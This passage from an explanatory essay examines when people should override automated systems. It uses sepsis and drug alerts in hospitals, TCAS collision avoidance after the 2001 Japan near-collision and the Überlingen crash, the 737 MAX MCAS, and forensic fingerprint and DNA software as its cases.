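Hospitals rarely have such evidence, and researchers have not agreed how to recognise alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a working definition in only one of the 22 systematic reviews they examined. They suggest looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also argue that a fatigued doctor would tend to override every type of alert at a similar rate. If doctors mostly dismiss one important type,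 they may have misjudged the risk, or the alert may be badly designed. Explaining the danger more clearly could then help more than reducing the number of alerts, which might remove some that patients need.

There is a good case for keeping drug alerts. The review *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found moderately strong evidence that ordering software with drug alerts reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries. Van der Sijs and colleagues recommend suppressing alerts that require no action, tailoring alerts more closely to the individual patient, sending less urgent ones to a pharmacist or nurse, and asking doctors why they override. The answers may not reveal much, because one of the most common reasons O'Sullivan and colleagues report is "Will monitor", which doesn't show whether the doctor thought about the warning or just wanted to close it.

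### Do better sepsis alerts save lives?

A sepsis alert is harder to judge than a drug alert because it predicts an illness that may not yet be obvious. In their 2021 study of Epic's first sepsis model, Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Epic, which had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, had reported substantially better performance.

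Part of the gap came from how each side decided who had sepsis and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. Epic also objected to the alert threshold. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company says a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but it would also miss more patients with sepsis, and it wouldn't improve the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

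Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A higher rate of sepsis normally makes a larger share of alerts correct, but in those hospitals the model was also worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. The study gives some support to oncology nurse Melissa Beebe's suspicion that an alert had failed to account for her patient's leukaemia, but nine hospitals are too few to show that cancer itself made the model perform worse.

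The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better in the 2026 validation described earlier, although about 87% of its alerts at Michigan were still false. That study tested how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether patients benefited.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored 590,736 inpatients for sepsis at five hospitals over two years. Its developers designed it so that a clinician evaluates each alert and confirms or dismisses it. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that sepsis patients were 18.7% less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. These patients also received antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours earlier, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Early detection of sepsis with the help of AI*. Among those the system marked as high risk, mortality was 4.5 percentage points lower (Medical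 Xpress, 2022).

Healthcare in Europe credits the system with reducing sepsis deaths by nearly 20%, which goes further than the study allows. The researchers compared quick and slow responses among patients who all had an alert, so they could not show how many patients would have died without TREWS. Freethink adds that a slow response may mean the team was overwhelmed, and its patients might do worse with or without the software. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but they describe the result as an association. Several of them had financial ties to Bayesian Health, a medical AI company.

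A newer tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, sorts patients into four risk levels. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* gives each level a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that result is among patients with sepsis than among patients without it. To update a patient's risk, a doctor multiplies the odds of sepsis by this ratio. A patient with a 20% chance of sepsis has odds of 0.25, so the calculation runs as follows:

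| Risk level | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sepsis after the result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 0.1 | 2% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 11% |
| High | 2.1 | 34% |
| Very high | 8.3 | 67% |

Risk levels give a doctor more information than an alert that is either on or off. She might watch a medium-risk patient, examine a high-risk one and start treating a very-high-risk one immediately. The ImmunoScore's AUC was 0.81 when researchers tested it on patients from outside the hospitals used to develop it. That doesn't prove it is better than Epic's model, because the studies covered different patients.

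To be useful, an alert also has to arrive before staff notice the problem. UC Davis Health piloted the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, in its bone-marrow transplant unit. Beebe told Scientific American that nurses were spotting the sickest patients much faster than the device. The hospital dropped it, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

### How a score becomes an order

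Adam Hart's dispute in Nevada shows how an advisory score can become an order in practice. The software only flagged the patient, but by the time Hart objected, the protocol and the charge nurse had turned the flag into an instruction to give fluids. Nobody had yet examined her and decided that she needed them. The hospital told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement, which may describe the software accurately but leaves out the protocol.

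The published accounts of the case differ on what treatment followed the physician's intervention. In a March 2025 Associated Press report, which Euronews published as *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids. In the later Scientific American article, it led to dopamine instead of fluids. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6873* (2026) reproduces only the Scientific American article.

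The two treatments are compatible, and Hart may have mentioned different parts of the same plan to different reporters. But if the woman did receive fluids slowly, the physician adjusted the protocol's treatment rather than rejecting it. The case would then support Hart's warning about a large, rapid infusion, but not the idea that the alert had prompted entirely the wrong treatment. Neither account includes the patient's outcome.

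### Who may refuse?

Some hospitals have rules on how staff may respond to an alert or an AI recommendation, and these rules vary in how much freedom they give staff to reject it.

| Hospital | Rule, as reported |
|---|---|
| Shenzhen Traditional Chinese Medicine Hospital | Physicians may override any AI recommendation. Nurses may reject AI-generated tasks but must consult a physician before overriding a diagnosis or treatment. |
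| Kaiser Permanente, Modesto, California | Bedside staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, but decide on care themselves. |
| UC Davis Health, California | Sepsis protocols are recommended, not required. |
| Hokkaido University Hospital, Japan | The system uses password overrides for alerts about dangerous drug combinations. |

The Shenzhen rules come from *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), and the Hokkaido rule comes from *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015). Requiring a password makes a warning harder to dismiss by reflex but still lets the doctor go ahead. A hard stop, which blocks the order altogether, is riskier because it can delay treatment, as Nanji and colleagues note.

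The Shenzhen hospital's policy is sensible for routine work. A nurse doesn't need to consult a doctor before ignoring a reminder to turn a patient who has just turned over. Hart objected to a treatment, so under these rules he would have had to consult a physician. A physician did become involved, but only because one overheard the argument. Peng and colleagues don't say whether a nurse must give a disputed treatment while waiting for the physician. In an emergency that may be the most important question, because a nurse can start a delayed infusion a few minutes later but can't easily take back fluid that has already reached a patient's lungs.

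The Shenzhen system automatically logs every override, but such a log misses disagreement from staff who comply anyway. Beebe thought the alert was wrong but still drew her patient's blood, so an override log would not have recorded her disagreement. A hospital could fix this by letting nurses record an objection even when they follow the instruction.

The Shenzhen policy also makes clinicians liable for harm if they override a correct AI recommendation. They remain responsible for the final decision if they follow a wrong one, but a nurse or doctor who is unsure may feel safer agreeing with the computer. Euronews reports that National Nurses United, the American nurses' union, is campaigning to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice. Such protection would remove one reason for following a doubtful alert, but a hospital would still need a way to deal with nurses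 who dismiss alerts without looking at the patient.

Strict protocols have advantages in sepsis care. Delay can be fatal, and a protocol lets a nurse begin treatment before a busy physician arrives. It also gives patients the same care whether the nurse on duty is a veteran or a recent graduate. But discretion also matters, because most alerts are false and nurses notice things missing from the record.

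A protocol can set a strict time limit for examining the patient and still leave the treatment to clinical judgement. At Michigan's error rates, staff would have to check between seven and eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. If each check took ten minutes, they would spend about 75 minutes per case, which seems reasonable for catching a deadly illness early. But Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser's Modesto hospital, estimated in Scientific American that about half of its alerts are false, and said that checking every one takes nurses away from patients whom staff already know to be at high risk.

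Hospitals can also write predictable exceptions, such as kidney failure, into the protocol. If the sepsis protocol had required nurses to check for dialysis before giving fluids, Hart's objection would have been part of the procedure, and he would not have needed anyone's permission to raise it.

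## When does aviation let the machine overrule the crew?

Airline pilots have less freedom to reject a collision-avoidance alert than doctors have to reject the alerts they receive. If an airliner's collision-avoidance system instructs the crew to climb, they must climb, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to descend. Regulators adopted this rule after a near-collision in 2001 and a collision in 2002. In both cases, one crew followed the controller while the other followed the system.

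### How two aircraft agree on who climbs

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on board the aircraft that works independently of controllers. About once a second it sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the change in distance gives the closing speed. The computer then estimates

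time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots are about 40 seconds from their closest approach. TCAS also projects both altitudes forward to calculate whether the aircraft will pass too close vertically.

At cruising height, the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) gives the crew a traffic advisory roughly 50 seconds before the predicted closest approach. A voice calls "traffic, traffic", which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilot to change or limit the aircraft's rate of climb or descent, but never to turn. Pilots should start to respond within five seconds. "Climb" means climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. If that isn't enough, the call becomes "increase climb", which means 2,500 feet per minute.

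When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio. As soon as one selects a climb, it sends that choice to the other, which then selects a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, a fixed tie-break makes one switch. Each crew hears only the instruction for its own aircraft.

### Japan, 31 January 2001

Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing towards 39,000 feet after leaving Tokyo. Flight 958, a DC-10 of the same airline, was cruising at 37,000 feet on a converging path. A supervised trainee controller was handling both flights. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed what followed from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

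| Time | Flight 907 (747) | Flight 958 (DC-10) | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:54:18–19 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 15:54:27 | | | Trainee tells 907 to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 15:54:34–35 | TCAS: "climb" | TCAS: "descend" | |
| 15:54:38 | | | Trainee tells 958 to turn; no reply |
| 15:54:43 | Starts to lose height | Starts to lose height | |
| 15:54:49 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | Trainee gives 958 another turn; no reply |
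| 15:54:55 | | | Supervisor tells "957" to descend; no such flight is nearby |
| 15:55:02 | | | Supervisor tells 907 to climb; no reply |
| 15:55:05–06 | Noses down further; TCAS: "increase climb" | Crew start to pull up | |
| 15:55:11 | Passes 958 | Passes 907 | |

The recorded altitudes of the two aircraft stayed within about 200 feet of each other for the last 20 seconds. The 747's captain estimated the closest vertical gap at about 10 metres. His final dive threw people and galley carts around the cabin and injured 100 of the 427 on board, nine of them seriously. The DC-10 carried another 250 people.

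The trainee had mixed up the two flights and given his instruction to the wrong aircraft. According to the *ACAS Bulletin* (2002) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, he meant to send the DC-10 down, a sound plan that matched the one TCAS selected a few seconds later.

The captain of the 747 told investigators that he ignored the advisory because he could see the DC-10, had already started down with the engines at idle, and might stall if he pulled up without enough thrust. He also assumed that the controller understood the whole traffic situation. According to EUROCONTROL, his airline's procedures at the time gave avoiding action by eye priority over an advisory. But he thought the DC-10 was flying level, when its crew were following an advisory to descend.

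His account also differs from the recordings. He remembered the traffic advisory sounding just after he began to descend, but it sounded eight seconds before the controller spoke.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Seventeen months later, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich. *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004; the BFU is Germany's air accident investigation bureau) describes how one of the two controllers on night duty had gone to rest and maintenance work had left the other without some of his usual equipment. The remaining controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision.

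| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS calls "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the 757 |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS calls "increase descent" in the 757 |
| 21:35:19 | The 757 crew report that they are descending on a TCAS advisory |
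| 21:35:24 | TCAS calls "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Aviation journalist David Learmount suggests that the controller's second call may have confirmed their decision to keep descending. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* recounts that the copilot of the other aircraft twice urged his captain to descend, the second time two seconds before the collision. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, including 60 passengers on the Tupolev, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

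The BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* puts the collision at 34,890 feet, so each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet. If both crews had followed the controller, the 757 would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended, and they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. If both had followed the machine, the Tupolev would have climbed while the 757 descended, and the gap would have been larger. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed the machine.

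This is why one pilot's override can stop both aircraft's systems from preventing a collision. In most of the disputes described so far, a mistaken override doesn't affect the algorithm's other verdicts. Here, the 757's instruction to descend was safe only if the Tupolev climbed. When the Tupolev's crew descended instead, the 757's crew were in danger because they had promptly followed their instruction.

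Disobeying a TCAS advisory can also endanger a third aircraft. EUROCONTROL describes a Boeing 737 whose pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a "climb" advisory. The other aircraft, a turboprop, had to descend much further than TCAS had first required, and so came into conflict with a third aircraft 2,000 feet below. If the 737 had climbed, the first two would have passed 600 feet apart and the third would not have been involved.

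### What the rules said, and what changed

The Tupolev's crew had good reason to think that the controller's instructions took priority. Flight International reports that the aircraft's flight manual, Russian regulations and the TCAS manufacturer's guidance all ranked controllers' instructions above an advisory. The BFU concluded that the system's design allowed for only one response, following the advisory. Johnson quotes the BFU's description of the international and national rules as "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".

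The Japanese investigators finished their report 11 days after the Überlingen collision. They asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to give advisories priority over controllers' instructions (Fullbrook, 2002). The BFU made a similar request in October 2002. ICAO amended its rules to give advisories this priority in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

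The rule has exceptions. A crew may depart from an advisory if following it would create a greater danger, such as hitting the ground or stalling (OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, gives both examples). American guidance also lets pilots decline an advisory if they definitely have the right aircraft in sight and can stay clear of it. These exceptions cover information that a pilot is likely to have and TCAS is likely to lack, so they work like a list of broken-leg cases written in advance.

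The American exception is the hardest to defend. EUROCONTROL warns that pilots can misjudge another aircraft's height and direction, or watch the wrong aircraft. In one of its cases, the pilot of a small jet saw a Boeing 747 and descended to avoid it, despite a "climb" advisory. The 747 was also descending, which was hard to see because its nose still pointed up, and the two aircraft passed 100 feet apart vertically.

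A pilot with a valid reason not to follow a TCAS advisory still shouldn't do the opposite of what it says. EUROCONTROL compares two Boeing 737s that each got a "climb" advisory while flying at their maximum certified altitude. One pilot decided he couldn't climb and descended instead, towards an aircraft that was descending on its own TCAS advisory. The other climbed only about 100 feet, but that increased the separation. A pilot who doubts that the aircraft can climb should at least stay level.

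Controllers have a matching duty. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the original clearance. Without this rule, a crew could still hear contradictory orders and have to choose between them.

In 2002, TCAS could reverse some advisories, but not reliably when both aircraft were descending together at nearly the same height. A later version of the software, 7.1, is better at detecting that an aircraft isn't following its advisory, and can then reverse the advisories to both aircraft. At Überlingen, this might have sent the 757 up while the Tupolev continued down. Europe made version 7.1 compulsory for airliners from December 2015.

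### How often do pilots comply?

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) checked 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and judged most of them in two ways. The strict method tested whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. The other method allowed for five seconds of reaction time and for the limits on how fast an airliner can change its vertical speed.

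| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

OPSGROUP and *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), both repeat the figure of 34% flying the wrong way, which is probably far too high. Nearly all of those cases were advisories to level off, and many of the aircraft had been climbing or descending too fast to do so within eight seconds. Very few pilots manoeuvred against the advisory as the Tupolev's crew did.

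Crews still responded poorly to the most urgent advisories, which tell them to climb or descend. After eight seconds, they were correctly following only 24% of these by the strict method, and 31% when the researchers allowed for reaction time. In close encounters, the average vertical separation was 407 feet for aircraft that followed a "descend" advisory and 60 feet for those that went the opposite way. These averages come from four cases and two cases respectively, so they illustrate the risk but can't be used to estimate it.

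One reason may be that many advisories seem unnecessary. About two-thirds were instructions to level off, typically issued because two aircraft were quickly approaching altitudes 1,000 feet apart. A pilot who already intends to level off at the right altitude may see no reason to hurry. This resembles the alert fatigue that doctors experience with prescribing software, although pilots get far fewer alerts. The data cover 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would see one about every ten years.

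That is too rare for anyone to develop the kind of intuition that Kahneman and Klein considered trustworthy. The rarity also makes the response hard to learn outside a simulator. Reversals are even rarer. The study found five among second advisories lasting at least eight seconds, and crews flew only two of them as required.

Airbus offers two functions that address these problems. One reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace, and the other lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre or guides the pilot through it. The second extends the machine's priority, since the crew no longer have to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

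A priority rule also depends on the machine being on. Michalski and Drozdowski examined two weeks of airline flights and found that 1.4% reported TCAS as not operating. Another 0.6% had it in a mode that announces traffic but never gives an instruction. In most of these cases, the crew had probably chosen the wrong setting.

### Why machine priority works here

At Überlingen the crews had 36 seconds between the TCAS advisory and the collision, which left no time to decide between conflicting instructions. A controller has to notice the conflict, work out a solution and explain it by radio, while TCAS does the equivalent in less than a second.

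TCAS also has better information. EUROCONTROL says that in 2002 controllers' radar updated every four to ten seconds, showed altitude in steps of 100 feet and could lag by up to 500 feet when an aircraft was climbing or descending. TCAS updated every second, in steps as small as 25 feet. A pilot has less information than either the controller or TCAS about what the other aircraft will do next.

TCAS also has a narrow task. It directs only the aircraft's vertical movement, usually for less than a minute, and everyone involved wants to avoid a collision. Engineers can simulate huge numbers of encounters and compare the results with recorded incidents. A sepsis protocol has a much wider task, because the right treatment depends on the patient's other illnesses and wishes.

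Aviation gives up even some good overrides to keep the crews' responses coordinated. A pilot who is right about his own aircraft can still cause a collision if he can't predict the other crew's response. In 84% of the encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski recorded, only one aircraft received an advisory, so overriding it could not have conflicted with an advisory to the other crew. But a pilot can't reliably tell whether the other crew has also received one, and a rule that required him to find out would use up the seconds he has to respond.

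### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) met few of these conditions. The 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s. At steep angles they tended to push the nose up, which made the controls feel too light as the aircraft approached a stall. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

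MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing first planned for MCAS to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected the movement with the trim switch, MCAS could act again five seconds later, and keep doing so as long as the sensor gave a high reading.

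On 29 October 2018, a replacement sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that a crew would treat a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault with a memorised procedure that ends with switching off the electric trim. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested this assumption realistically. The same faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude, so the crew had several apparent emergencies at once. Pilots instinctively pull back on the control column when the nose drops. On earlier 737s this stopped the electric trim from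 pushing the nose down, but on the MAX it did not stop MCAS.

The same aircraft had malfunctioned the day before. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but they didn't record that they had done so. The next crew never heard about the dangerous fault this override had revealed. Indonesian investigators listed the missing record among the factors that contributed to the crash.

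After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off. The crew switched off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. The electric trim later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that it played a central part but thought the Ethiopian report had too little about the crew's handling of the aircraft, including their failure to reduce thrust.

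The pilots on both flights had full authority to override MCAS, but it helped little. One crew didn't know what was pushing the nose down, and the other couldn't trim the aircraft by hand after cutting off the electric trim. An institution that cites an override as its safeguard needs to test it with ordinary users, under the conditions in which the algorithm is likely to fail.

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each genuine rise in the angle of attack, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Boeing added MCAS to the manuals, and the FAA required simulator training. These changes made a false activation less likely and made the pilot's override work.

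### Limits a pilot can or cannot exceed

TCAS only issues instructions, and a pilot who disobeys them meets no physical resistance. Airbus has gone further since the A320 entered service in 1988. In normal operation, its flight computers won't let the pilot bank beyond 67 degrees, load the aircraft beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity or raise the nose so far that the wing stalls. On Boeing's computer-controlled airliners, such as the 777, the control wheel becomes harder to turn if the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

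Airbus argues that a frightened pilot needs to act quickly without having to judge where the limit is. A pilot about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the best climb available without risking a stall. Boeing argues that nobody can foresee every emergency, and that a pilot may sometimes need to risk damaging the aircraft to save it. Supporters of Boeing's view point to a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. The crew pulled out with a load of about five times gravity, twice the Airbus limit, and landed safely, though the aircraft was badly damaged. The example only partly supports Boeing's view, because Airbus-style limits might have prevented the dive, which began when the crew let the aircraft roll over after an engine lost power.

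The ditching of an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River in 2009 is evidence both for and against letting the machine overrule the crew. The computers kept the slow, powerless aircraft from stalling, but American investigators found that they also reduced the effect of the captain's last attempt to raise the nose before the plane hit the water.

Hard limits depend on good data, as MCAS did. Airbus uses three angle-of-attack sensors so that two sound ones can outvote a faulty one. On a Lufthansa A321 in 2014, two sensors froze in nearly the same position and outvoted the third, which was working. The computers wrongly calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and lowered its nose. It lost about 4,000 feet while the pilots held the stick back. They regained normal control by switching off some of the air data units, which made the computers drop the limit. Airbus pilots can therefore override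 the limit, but only if they know which switches to use and have enough height left to use them.

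## How do forensic examiners and courts challenge software?

A fingerprint examiner can take hours or days to check what a computer suggests, and a defendant's lawyers may then have months to look for a mistake, whereas a pilot who gets a collision warning has no time to question it. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to judge the evidence afresh and the people challenging the software can learn enough about it to show where it went wrong.

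### A ranked list of fingerprints

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, they can search for it in a database. The software returns a list of the most similar prints on file, ranked by score, but doesn't declare a match. An examiner compares the candidates with the crime-scene print and decides whether any came from the same finger.

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a copy to the FBI, whose database returned 20 candidates. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth on the list. An FBI examiner declared a match, and two colleagues agreed. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to defend the match, and agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May an expert the court had appointed for the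 defence also confirmed the match, but the same day the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, and the US government later apologised and paid him $2 million.

The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and found that the two men's prints were unusually alike, and that the FBI's examiners had partly reasoned in a circle. Once they had found several real similarities, they began to see details in the blurred crime-scene print that were clear only in Mayfield's. One area didn't fit, and they explained it away as a separate touch. The colleague who checked the match knew the first examiner's conclusion, so his agreement added little. The Spanish police had done their own comparison, and their disagreement was the FBI's best evidence that something was wrong.

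A large database makes this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose only one fingerprint in 100 million resembles a crime-scene print closely enough to fool an examiner. A database holding all ten prints of 40 million people would still contain about four such prints, and good software would put them near the top of the list.

Dror and colleagues (2012) tested whether the ranking influences examiners. They gave each of 23 examiners 160 lists of 15 candidates as part of their normal casework, and varied the position of the true match. The position affected how often examiners ruled out the true match or called it inconclusive. When examiners picked the wrong person, they more often picked someone near the top of the list, even when the right person appeared further down.

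It is sensible for examiners to concentrate on the top of the software's candidate list if the right person is usually there. But the ranking has then already influenced the examiner's opinion, and a court may treat that opinion as independent support for the software's result. A laboratory could shuffle the candidates and hide their scores, though examiners would then spend more time on unlikely matches.

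A more general safeguard is linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues set out in 2015. It applies the idea of recording a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, and works like this for a fingerprint:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features, with her confidence in each.
2. She then sees the candidate's print and compares the two.
3. She may revise her notes, within limits, but has to record what she changed and when.

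The procedure allows examiners to change which features they have marked because a clear print can help them make sense of a smudged one. The procedure also lets a reviewer see which features an examiner noticed only after she knew what to look for. In a 2015 study by Ulery and colleagues, 170 examiners marked up pairs of prints, and they added or removed features in 90% of the cases where they declared a match. In the one false match, the examiner had added nearly all of the supposedly shared features during the comparison.

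### How software weighs a DNA mixture

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at about 20 places where people commonly differ. At each place a person has two alleles, or versions, one from each parent. A good sample from one person is easy to read. A swab from a door handle may contain DNA from four people, with some alleles too faint to detect and some false signals from the laboratory process. Two experts can easily disagree about whether such a sample contains a suspect's DNA.

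Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how well competing explanations fit such a sample. Its result is a likelihood ratio, like the ones that come with the Sepsis ImmunoScore's risk levels. For DNA, the formula is:

likelihood ratio = chance of this DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ chance of this result if an unknown person contributed instead

The two leading programs in the United States are STRmix and TrueAllele. According to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026), STRmix's developers said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases.

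A simplified example shows how the ratio works. A faint sample from one person shows a single allele, number 12, at one tested location. One in ten alleles at that location in the population is a 12. The suspect has a 12 and a 15, so he can be the source only if his 15 went undetected. In this example, any allele has a 20% chance of going undetected, and there is no contamination.

If the suspect left the sample, the chance of seeing only a 12 is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. An unknown person could produce the same result in two ways. They might have two 12s (a 1% chance), with the test detecting at least one of them (96%), or they might have one 12 and some other allele (18%), with the test detecting only the 12 (16%). The combined chance is 0.01 × 0.96 + 0.18 × 0.16, or 3.84%. The likelihood ratio is 16 ÷ 3.84, or about 4.2, which slightly favours the prosecution.

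The answer changes if the program assumes that alleles hardly ever go missing.

| Assumed chance that an allele goes undetected | 20% | 0.5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of the result if the suspect left the sample | 16% | 0.50% |
| Chance of the result if an unknown person did | 3.8% | 1.09% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.2 | 0.46 |

A ratio below 1 favours the defence. Programs multiply the ratios from each place, so a small disagreement becomes a large one. If five places all gave this result, the first assumption would make the evidence more than 1,250 times as likely if the suspect was the source than if he wasn't, while the second would make it about 50 times as likely if he wasn't. Real programs also use the strength of each signal, so they don't rely on one fixed figure, but they still need assumptions about how signals vary.

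The ratio isn't the probability that the suspect is the source, which can be low even when the ratio is large. If 10,000 people could have left the sample and nothing else pointed to the suspect, a ratio of 1,250 would mean only an 11% chance that he left it.

### Two programs, two answers

New York prosecutors charged Oral Hillary, a college soccer coach, with killing 12-year-old Garrett Phillips, his former girlfriend's son, in Potsdam in 2011. TrueAllele analysed DNA from the boy's fingernails and found no statistical support for a link to Hillary. Prosecutors later had the same evidence analysed with STRmix, which did support a link. In August 2016, the judge in *People v. Hillary* excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory that had processed the DNA had not validated the program for its own use. He tried the case without a jury and acquitted Hillary the next month.

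The judge didn't have to decide which program was right, and the case can't show which was, because nobody knows for certain whose DNA was in the sample. Programs can reach different answers because their designers or users have made different choices about:

- how strong a signal must be before the program treats it as data;
- how many people contributed to the sample, and in what proportions;
- how much the signals from one person's alleles normally vary;
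- how often alleles go undetected and false signals appear.

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in Probabilistic Genotyping of Low Template DNA*, traced a similar disagreement between STRmix and TrueAllele in a federal case, comparing their results at each DNA location. Both programs favoured the explanation that the defendant had not contributed, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave one between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. A juror would treat 24 very differently from several million. Thompson attributed the gap to differences in modelling, signal thresholds and estimated mixture proportions, and to a special procedure that TrueAllele used at some locations.

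If a second program gives a different result, this can reveal that the first result depends on contestable assumptions. Agreement is less informative, because the programs may share a mistake. For example, if an analyst enters three contributors for a DNA sample that has four, both programs may be wrong in the same way.

### Reading the code or testing the program

Defendants have also asked to see how the software works. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele and the defence requested its source code. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, regards the code as a trade secret. It argued that an expert doesn't need to read some 170,000 lines of code to find out whether the program works, because validation studies test it directly on samples from known people. In 2021 an appeals court ordered the company to give defence experts access to the code under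 conditions that would keep it confidential.

The company was right that reading code is a poor way to estimate an error rate, such as how often the program gets a four-person mixture wrong. But validation studies find only faults that affect the samples in the study. New York City's laboratory had already validated its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, when Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert in a federal case, examined its code in 2016. He found a function that discarded some of the data under certain conditions. Published accounts of the program had not mentioned it. Once an expert finds such a function, the laboratory can run new tests to measure its effect on results, so code review and validation work better together.

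Most defendants can't pay for either. They depend heavily on the laboratory's own tests being good.

### Tests that satisfy the standard

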